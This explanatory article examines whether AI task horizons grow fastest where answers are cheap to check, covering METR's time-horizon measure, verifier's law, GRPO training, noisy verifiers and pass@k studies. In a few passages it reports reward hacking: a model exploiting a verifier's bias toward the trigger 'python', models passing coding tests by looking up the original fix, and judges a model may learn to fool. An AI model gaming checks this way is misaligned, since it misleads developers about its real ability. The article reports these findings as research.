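# Do AI task horizons grow fastest where answers are cheap to check?

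## What task horizons and verifiability mean

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On software tasks, the horizons of the best systems have grown exponentially since 2019. Many researchers expect horizons to grow fastest in fields where answers are easy to check, mainly mathematics and programming, because developers now train AI by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that a program marks as correct. If they are right, the best-known measurements of AI progress come from unusually favourable fields and overstate progress on work that is hard to check.

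Some tasks are much easier to check than others. When a programmer fixes a bug, the project may already include a test that fails if the bug is present and passes if it is gone. Running the test takes seconds and largely settles whether the fix worked. When the leader of a research group chooses what to study next, the decision may take an afternoon, but nobody will know for a year or more whether it was a good one. Even then, colleagues may disagree, since nobody carried out the projects that the group turned down. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that MIT Technology Review treated the central question as how far progress on automatically checked tasks carries over to work like the research leader's.

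### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The researchers began with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trade back-testing program to run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much.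 The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, and each attempt counted as either a success or a failure.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues described the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, whatever the slope. The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

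p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

So each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same number, 2^β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write the model similarly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with the log of the odds falling linearly as the log of human time rises.

The slope, β, determines how sharply the success rate falls around the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so if the 80% horizon is five times shorter, then 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, about 90% on the nine-minute simulation repair, and about 23% on an eight-hour task. With a slope of 2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be one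 hour and the chance on an eight-hour task would be about 6%. If the slope stays at 0.86, doubling the 50% horizon to four hours raises the chance on an eight-hour task from 23% to a little over a third, which is well short of double.

Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure.

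A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon reflects differences between tasks more than an even chance of success on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the material, so "two hours" is closer to what a freelancer or new hire does in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project does in that time.

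Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, warns in a note for METR that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over tasks of that length to an AI. Where mistakes are serious and the output is hard to check, an AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using. Checking matters here even if it has no effect on training, because a user with a good test can rerun the AI until an attempt passes, rather than having no easy way to tell which half of the attempts are wrong.

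Task horizons also rest on the assumption that human time predicts how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 of METR's software tasks and found that it holds well overall but breaks down between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller step than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The assumption can fail more badly outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the correlation is weak, the fitted curve is nearly flat, so a small change in the data can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%.

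### Why the tasks are mostly software

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs scored every task behind the original trend. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gave three reasons for choosing these fields. The dangers METR worries about most depend on these skills, AI developers have concentrated on them, and benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) are far easier to run when a program can check the output. It is very hard, for example, to write code that decides whether a piece of fiction is good. Rein accepted that the developers' focus on software could make AI look more capable than it is at other work, though he thought the same training methods might extend to that work if they prove general.

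Measuring a task horizon also requires a verifier, which is something or someone that checks the work. The verifier determines whether the AI succeeded and which human attempts count as successes. Only those successful human attempts are used to calculate the task's length. For the bug fix, a test suite can check both the AI's work and the human attempts. For the research direction, somebody would first have to define a successful choice, and two sensible judges could produce different horizons from the same answers.

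Kwa also points out in the METR note that any task a program can grade can be used to train models. To avoid overstating real-world ability at all, an evaluator using such tasks would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies have built for training, which is hard for a small non-profit. Kwa and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that realistic tasks can rarely be scored automatically and that models did worse on messier tasks.

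### What makes work verifiable

Verifiability means how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge a finished piece of work. It is separate from the task's length. The eight-hour trading task is long but easy to check, because a program can time the new code and compare its output with the old code's. Someone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

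*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares the effort of solving a problem with the effort of checking the solution. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei concludes that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law.

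Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions. For each condition, the table lists one task that meets it and one that fails it. Most of the examples are Wei's.

| Condition | A task that meets it | A task that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | A competition mathematics problem with an answer key | A short story |
| Fast to verify: a check takes seconds | A completed sudoku | A new diet, which needs a trial lasting years |
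| Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once | A programming exercise with a test suite | An essay that a person must fact-check line by line |
| Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality closely | Code with tests that cover nearly every case | Code with two or three tests, which a wrong program can pass |
| Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions | Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons | A single pass-or-fail question, where a near miss earns the same zero as a blank page |

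The bug fix meets the first four conditions if its test is good, but it fails the last because the test gives only a pass or a fail. This matters little because, as Wei points out, a developer can average the results over many problems to get a graded score. Choosing a research direction does badly on all five conditions.

Preparation can change a task's place in the table. An expert might need to read the whole solution to a hard competition problem if there is no answer key, but with a key, a program can compare two numbers. Most of the work goes into preparing the key once, and every later check takes almost no effort. Calling a whole field verifiable is therefore a little imprecise. Programming, for example, includes plenty of work that no test suite captures, such as making the code understandable to the next engineer.

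Wei supports the law by observing that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions and that AI has so far solved most of those benchmarks. Wei also says that a benchmark failing those conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence because the historical record would then contain very few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the easy ones. AI could have been improving just as fast on work that nobody could conveniently score. The law also describes how easy it is to train AI on a task, so a further inference is needed to apply it to how many months a horizon takes to double.

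Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described a similar idea by comparing two kinds of software. Ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, "easily automates what you can specify", as quoted in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*. A payroll program works because somebody can write down the rules for calculating pay. In Software 2.0, developers set an objective and training finds a neural network that meets it. This approach "easily automates what you can verify". For example, nobody can write down rules for finding an arbitrary bug, but developers can check whether it has been fixed by running a test.

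Karpathy's underlying question is how far an AI can "practice" a task. In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, practice requires a setting that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible), and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Resetting is not on Wei's list, which covers only how attempts are judged. A developer can restore the buggy code and let the AI try ten thousand times, but a research group cannot go back to last January and choose differently.

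Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) says that an AI has to improve at tasks it cannot practise by imitating human examples, or through skills learned elsewhere that may generalise. It describes the result as a "jagged" frontier, where mathematics and code progress rapidly, possibly past the best experts, while creative and strategic work lags.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Lags" could mean that creative work is some distance behind and keeping pace, or that it is falling further back every month. The popular claim about checking and AI progress runs that ambiguity together with two other questions. It helps to pull apart three statements:

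1. Training on verifiable rewards causes horizons to grow faster in the fields where developers use it.
2. Hard-to-verify work is behind, either in the length of its horizon or in the speed at which the horizon doubles.
3. Trends measured in checkable fields do not carry over to hard-to-verify work, so forecasters should not apply them there.

Being easy to check could speed up AI progress without creating a gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. This would happen if training on mathematics and code made models better at reasoning in general, so that progress sped up on both kinds of task together. A gap could also have some other cause. Rein's remark that developers have concentrated on software suggests that money, data and paying customers may have gone to the same fields that happen to be easy to check.

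Timing alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over the same few months, developers increased both their use of reinforcement learning and the computing power spent on each answer. Epoch AI also cautioned that the three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

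Whether a trend carries over depends on which kind of gap there is. A level gap is a difference in how long the horizons are on a given date. A growth gap is a difference in how fast they double. With invented figures for coding and for research judgment:

- Level gap: coding stands at 16 hours and judgment at 1 hour, and both double every 4 months. In two years they reach 1,024 hours and 64 hours.
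- Growth gap: both stand at 16 hours, but coding doubles every 4 months and judgment every 8. In two years they reach 1,024 hours and 128 hours.

With the level gap, the horizon for judgment tasks stays one-sixteenth as long as the horizon for coding tasks. That is a difference of four doublings, so judgment tasks always reach a given horizon 16 months after coding tasks, and a forecaster can use the coding trend with the dates shifted. With the growth gap, the two horizons start out equal, but after two years the coding horizon is eight times as long, and the ratio keeps growing. Judgment tasks are 12 months behind by then, and every further month adds half a month to the delay. A forecaster who used the coding trend would make larger errors the further ahead they forecast. Both gaps can exist at once.

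A difference in horizon length between two kinds of task is, on its own, weak evidence about the effect of checking. Kwa reports in the METR note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through on-screen menus, than for software and research tasks, and attributes this partly to poor perception. That gap is between five and seven doublings, even though a program can often check whether a click landed in the right place.

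Horizon levels are also measured less reliably than growth rates. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those timings, as large as the typical spread between people, shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number changes the level but not the doubling time, so a twofold difference in level between two fields could easily come from who did the timing.

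An error that grows with task length, or that mainly affects newer models, distorts the estimated doubling time as well as the horizons themselves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such mistake, whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, which barely changes a doubling time estimated from six years of data. It changes an estimate from a single year much more, and few measurements of hard-to-verify work go back much further than that.

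## Why cheap checking should speed up learning, and rival explanations

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on attempts that a program scores. A training run needs a very large number of scores, and each round has to wait for them, so cheap, fast and accurate checks should speed up learning. How much they help depends on the details of a single training step.

### One step of RLVR

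The Chinese AI company DeepSeek popularised RLVR with its R1 model, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a GRPO step into four parts:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the attempt's advantage.
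4. The training program adjusts the model so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative advantages become less likely.

In symbols, if r is the score of one attempt, its advantage is:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two pass the test. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so successes are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer.

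If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that group, however much computing power the attempts used.

This is a particular problem for long tasks. On the success curve used earlier, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 succeeds on about 23% of eight-hour tasks. If every attempt had that chance of success, 12% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass. That share would rise to about 56% for 40-hour tasks and about 83% for 160-hour tasks, which are roughly a month of work. The real shares would be higher because failures cluster on particular tasks. For example, a model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a 50% success rate but learns from none of them.

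Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, counts how many pairs of one passing and one failing attempt a group of attempts provides for comparison. A group of eight has 16 such pairs if four attempts pass, 12 if two pass, seven if one passes and none if all fail. In Rad and colleagues' theory, learning is also fastest at a pass rate of about 50%. So to keep a horizon growing, a developer needs a steady supply of longer tasks that the model can sometimes solve, each with a way to check the answer.

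Beliaev found that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard mathematics problems within 16 tries. To improve on this, he started each attempt with part of a correct solution, adjusted its length so that about half the attempts succeeded, and gradually withdrew the help. With the same training compute, this multiplied the smallest model's unaided accuracy on new problems by 2.1. But the method requires a correct solution to every problem, and those are easiest to collect in fields where answers are already easy to check.

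*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This is weak evidence that such problems slow learning, since a better model would fail less often anyway.

Other training methods can help a model learn something from a group of failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other results in the group, so that when all eight attempts fail, each becomes less likely. This still doesn't show the model what a correct answer looks like. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training never raises the model's chance of success on a problem if that chance starts at exactly zero.

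Even a pass gives little guidance on a long task, because a single score covers hundreds of decisions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, links stalls and collapses in training on long tasks to sparse, hard-to-verify rewards. A research plan offers few checks along the way, while a long programming task has at least some, such as whether the code compiles.

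### Verifiers that make mistakes

Real verifiers pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, s the chance that the verifier passes a right attempt, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. The expected reward is:

p × s + (1 − p) × f = f + (s − f)p

The first f is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Because of the remaining term, raising the true success rate by one percentage point raises the expected reward by only s − f points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors shrink the expected training signal to exactly s − f times its error-free size if the training program doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If it does divide, the size of the update also depends on how the errors change the spread of the scores.

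A verifier with s = 0.8 and f = 0.4 passes 80% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. If two of eight attempts are right, it passes an average of 1.6 right attempts and 2.4 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong answers. The model can still learn over many groups of attempts, because a right attempt is twice as likely to pass as a wrong one, but the signal is only 0.4 times as strong as with a perfect verifier.

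A developer needs more attempts to make up for a weaker signal. Random scatter in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so reducing it to 0.4 times its former size takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many attempts. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as 1/(s − f)², assuming each attempt contributes about as much scatter as before.

Rad and colleagues get a smaller penalty of about 1/(s − f), which means twice as many training steps when s − f is 0.5. Their theory ignores the scatter from using a limited number of attempts, so the penalty depends only on the strength of the signal. With a very large number of attempts per step, training with the verifier whose s − f is 0.4 would take about 2.5 times as many steps.

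The next table applies the 1/(s − f)² rule to measured error rates. The rates in the first two rows come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, and those in the other three come from El Mansouri and colleagues. The last column is calculated from those rates and would be 1 for a perfect verifier.

| Verifier and task | s | f | s − f | Relative attempts needed |
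|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, competition mathematics | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Language model as judge, same mathematics problems | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| AceMath reward model, school mathematics | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| Llama-based reward model, school mathematics | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-based reward model, programming | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 18 |

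Replacing the rule-based checker with a language model roughly triples the number of attempts needed on the same competition problems. The programming figure is much worse because that reward model accepts more than half of the wrong programs. Even in a field with excellent tests, the signal can be poor if the developer uses a different verifier.

False passes also do more damage on harder tasks. If only one attempt in 100 is right, the verifier with s = 0.8 and f = 0.4 passes an average of 0.8 right attempts and 39.6 wrong ones, so about 2% of the rewards go to right answers. The share was 40% in the earlier example, where two of eight attempts were right.

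Experiments that deliberately add errors to training scores give mixed results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python exercises and inverted all the scores in a group of attempts 20% of the time. It performed within one percentage point of a model trained on correct scores, though the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The pattern of errors also seemed to matter. At a 10% error rate, inverting scores for whole groups lowered the best score by about one point, while inverting them for individual attempts lowered it by nearly four.

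El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in some models. With s = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the final accuracy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mathematics benchmark fell from 52% to 25%, while that of a three-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed. They also proved that when training penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, random errors can lower its final accuracy as well as slow its learning.

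All these calculations assume random errors. More attempts average out random errors, but *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that they do not remove a systematic bias. A model can learn to exploit such a bias even when the verifier's average error rate is low. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier.

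### Cost and delay

If an automatic check costs $0.001 and an expert review costs $50, then 100,000 automatic checks cost $100 and 100,000 expert reviews cost $5 million. If the experts were as unreliable as the verifier with s = 0.8 and f = 0.4, matching the signal from 100,000 perfect checks would take about 625,000 reviews and cost about $31 million.

The attempts also cost money. If each attempt takes $1 of computing power, the total cost with expert review is about 51 times the total with automatic checks, far less than the 50,000-fold difference in the price of a check. For long tasks that cost $50 per attempt, expert review only doubles the total. Automatic checks are not always cheap, either. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as an important bottleneck in training AI agents to program.

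Developers can also save money by accepting a noisier verifier. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice between many cheap, noisy rewards and fewer expensive, accurate ones. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a model judge costs $0.05 with s − f = 0.4, and an expert costs $50 with s − f = 0.9. Dividing the combined cost of an attempt and its check by (s − f)² gives about $6.60 for the judge and $63 for the expert for the same amount of training signal, so the judge is almost ten times cheaper if its errors are random. High prices for expert review therefore don't rule out training on hard-to-verify work, but they push developers towards judges that a model may learn to fool.

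Delay is harder to overcome by spending more. Each round of training should start with the model that the last one produced, so if a check takes a week, a developer can run about 52 rounds in a year. Plesner and colleagues' runs lasted about 260 rounds, which would take five years at that pace. Hiring a thousand reviewers would allow more attempts per round but no more rounds. A developer could make several updates from each batch of results, but would be training on attempts from an increasingly outdated model. A research direction that takes a year to judge would allow one round a year.

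Wei says this speed of iteration is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. The advantage of quick checking shrinks as attempts get longer. If an attempt takes ten minutes, an instant check allows about a thousand times as many rounds as a check that takes a week. If an attempt takes a day, it allows only eight times as many.

Faster learning can put a field ahead without shortening its doubling time. Suppose, as a simple model, that the horizon in each field depends on the amount of useful training signal, and that developers double this amount every six months in both fields. A field that needs 6.25 times as many attempts then stays about 2.6 doublings, or 16 months, behind. Slower growth requires a disadvantage that increases over time. This could happen if checks became noisier or slower as tasks got longer, or if developers ran out of qualified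 reviewers. Long delays could also cause it, because extra spending doesn't give developers more time to wait for results.

### When checking is not the easier part

The case for RLVR relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation when the rule for judging an answer is simpler than the skill of producing one, because a simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn. If so, the advantage should be small for work such as choosing a research direction, where judging well takes much the same expertise as choosing well.

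Sudoku and similar examples that people often use are weak evidence that checking work is generally easier than doing it. They come from NP, a class that includes only problems with solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking is sometimes harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

This may rarely matter to customers in practice, because they can reject any program they can't follow and ask for a clearer one. A developer training an AI can do the same, but this lowers s because it rejects good work that is hard to understand. Rejecting unclear programs also doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. One failed input proves that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none means accounting for every possible input.

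Many checks, like competition answer keys, exist only because someone has already solved the problem. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without the key, checking is almost as hard as solving. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how it prepares programming tasks. It takes a bug that human programmers have already fixed, restores the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the programmers' tests as the verifier. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This method can produce a great many tasks, but only from problems that people have already solved.

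Proof checkers such as Lean avoid part of this difficulty, since they can check a new proof without an answer key. But somebody still has to state the theorem correctly. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

Programming also becomes harder to check as tasks grow. The Qwen Team argues that tests capture only a small part of what a user wants, and that no test suite written in advance can cover a long project whose instructions leave most of the details open. Expert reviewers can judge more of the user's intent, but there are too few of them to score training runs at scale. The team also found that many of the tasks its model never solved had unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. So when every attempt in a group fails, the cause is sometimes a flawed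 task rather than a difficult one.

Models also find ways to pass tests without solving the task, such as looking up the original fix. After the Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and monitoring for cheating, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three programming benchmarks, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If checks on code get worse as projects get longer, progress on long programming tasks could slow towards the pace of progress on hard-to-verify work.

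### Other reasons code and mathematics might lead

Code and mathematics have other advantages that could explain rapid progress even if checking made no difference.

One rival explanation is the abundance of worked examples in public code and textbooks, which models can learn to imitate. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) separated the effect of examples from the effect of a verifier, using 1,877 artificial tasks about diagnosing failures in AI training that a program could grade. Learning from demonstrations produced most of the improvement. RLVR then added only 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of task, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.33 points on less familiar ones. The RLVR stage lasted just 60 steps, and the model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so GRPO, which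 learns from differences between attempts, had little to learn from. The experiment shows that models can improve in a checkable field mainly through examples, but it is weak evidence about much larger RLVR runs.

General gains from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, are another possible explanation. Rad and colleagues' theory fits this explanation because, under it, RLVR strengthens solutions that a model can already produce but cannot create ones the model has no chance of finding.

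Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on an established mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a newer competition. Qwen's earlier training data may have included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still dispute the cause, but an improvement on an old mathematics benchmark after RLVR is not enough to show that accurate checking produced it.

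Developers may also have put more effort into code and mathematics, as Rein suggested for software. Customers pay for programming tools, which gives developers a reason to work on code, but competition mathematics earns little directly, so demand alone is a poor explanation for progress there. Effort and demand are also hard to separate from ease of checking. If a company invests in mathematics because answers are easy to check, that spending is one way easy checking speeds up progress, and comparing only fields with equal spending would hide that effect.

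Finally, code and mathematics are purely digital, so a model can work on them without waiting for an experiment or a delivery. The same is true of business strategies and short stories, so they make a useful comparison.

| Explanation | Predicted level gap | Predicted growth gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Checkable work is ahead, mainly since developers began using RLVR heavily | Only if delays, a shortage of reviewers or worsening checks increasingly hold back other work | Tasks with good and poor checks in the same field improve equally fast |
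| Abundant text data | Well-documented fields are ahead, including hard-to-verify ones such as essay writing | Small, and shrinking as developers use up the available text | Rapid progress on checkable tasks with few written examples |
| Developers' priorities | Favoured fields are ahead | Yes, while effort on those fields grows faster than effort elsewhere | Unequal progress despite similar effort |
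| Commercial demand | Profitable fields are ahead, whether or not they are checkable | Yes, while revenue attracts ever more investment | Rapid progress on checkable work with few paying customers |
| Purely digital work | Digital work is ahead of physical work | Yes between digital and physical work, but not within digital work | Hard-to-verify digital work falls further behind code |
| General pretraining | Fields differ in their starting points | None, because all fields improve together | Doubling times differ persistently between fields |

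Almost all these explanations predict longer task horizons in code and mathematics, so finding longer horizons there does little to show which explanation is right. If horizons grew faster in code than in other digital work, that would count against the explanations based on pretraining and on tasks being purely digital, but developers' priorities or commercial demand could still be the cause. Separating their effects from that of easy checking requires comparisons within a field, such as similar programming tasks with and without good tests, or training experiments that change only the reward.

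## Training experiments: how far gains on checkable problems spread

The most direct way to see what RLVR changes is to test the same model before and after training. Researchers have repeatedly found large gains on the kind of problem used in training, but they disagree about whether those gains include new abilities and how far they spread to other kinds of tasks.

### Gains inside the trained field

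DeepSeek's R1 project showed how much a model could gain from automatic checks alone. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, without the usual stage of learning to imitate good answers. The rewards came from a program that matched final answers against a key, ran code, and checked that the output had the required layout, according to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This training raised the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

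R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, in several stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that one stage gave the model its advanced writing ability by adding examples unrelated to reasoning. A final stage used learned scores for human preferences. R1's good prose is therefore poor evidence that training on mathematics improves writing. The extra stages made little difference to mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8%. A Nature Asia press release said some tasks, such as software engineering, had not yet improved markedly.

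Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to much longer tasks. *PivotRL* (2026) presents a method that Nvidia used for its Nemotron-3-Super model. Training with this method on customer conversations with tools, agentic programming, terminal use and web search raised accuracy in those fields by an average of 14.11 points, compared with 9.94 for imitation training. Almost none of the gain spread to other fields, including mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, where accuracy rose by 0.21 points after reinforcement learning and fell by 9.48 after imitation training.

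### Does RLVR teach anything new?

A model can score higher because it solves problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve some of the time. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and a base model (the model before RLVR) has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After RLVR, it always solves six and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 60%. The base model first overtakes the trained model at nine attempts per problem, when its expected score is 61%. With 32 attempts, the base model's expected score is 97%, while the trained model's is still 60%.

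Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Programming models showed the same pattern. In a separate training run on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, the share of those problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

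Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to produce programs that pass a full set of tests.

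*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled, the untrained model solved 23.5% of them in one attempt, 78% within eight and all 29 within 64.

The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Nvidia researchers argued that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep its answers varied, and reported that it found solutions the base model could not find even when sampled many times. The gains were clearest where the base model had been weak.

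Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of the ProRL researchers, retested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash?*. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training had raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but never solved 175 that the base model did. Chance affects whether a very rare success turns up in a sample, but it should affect both models, so it doesn't easily explain such a large difference. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the first version of ProRL still did better than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested.

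Later work suggests both sides describe real effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also proved that a model can solve more problems within a given number of attempts without learning any new strategy, if training makes a very rare strategy more common, so a rise in pass@1024 doesn't prove a new ability either.

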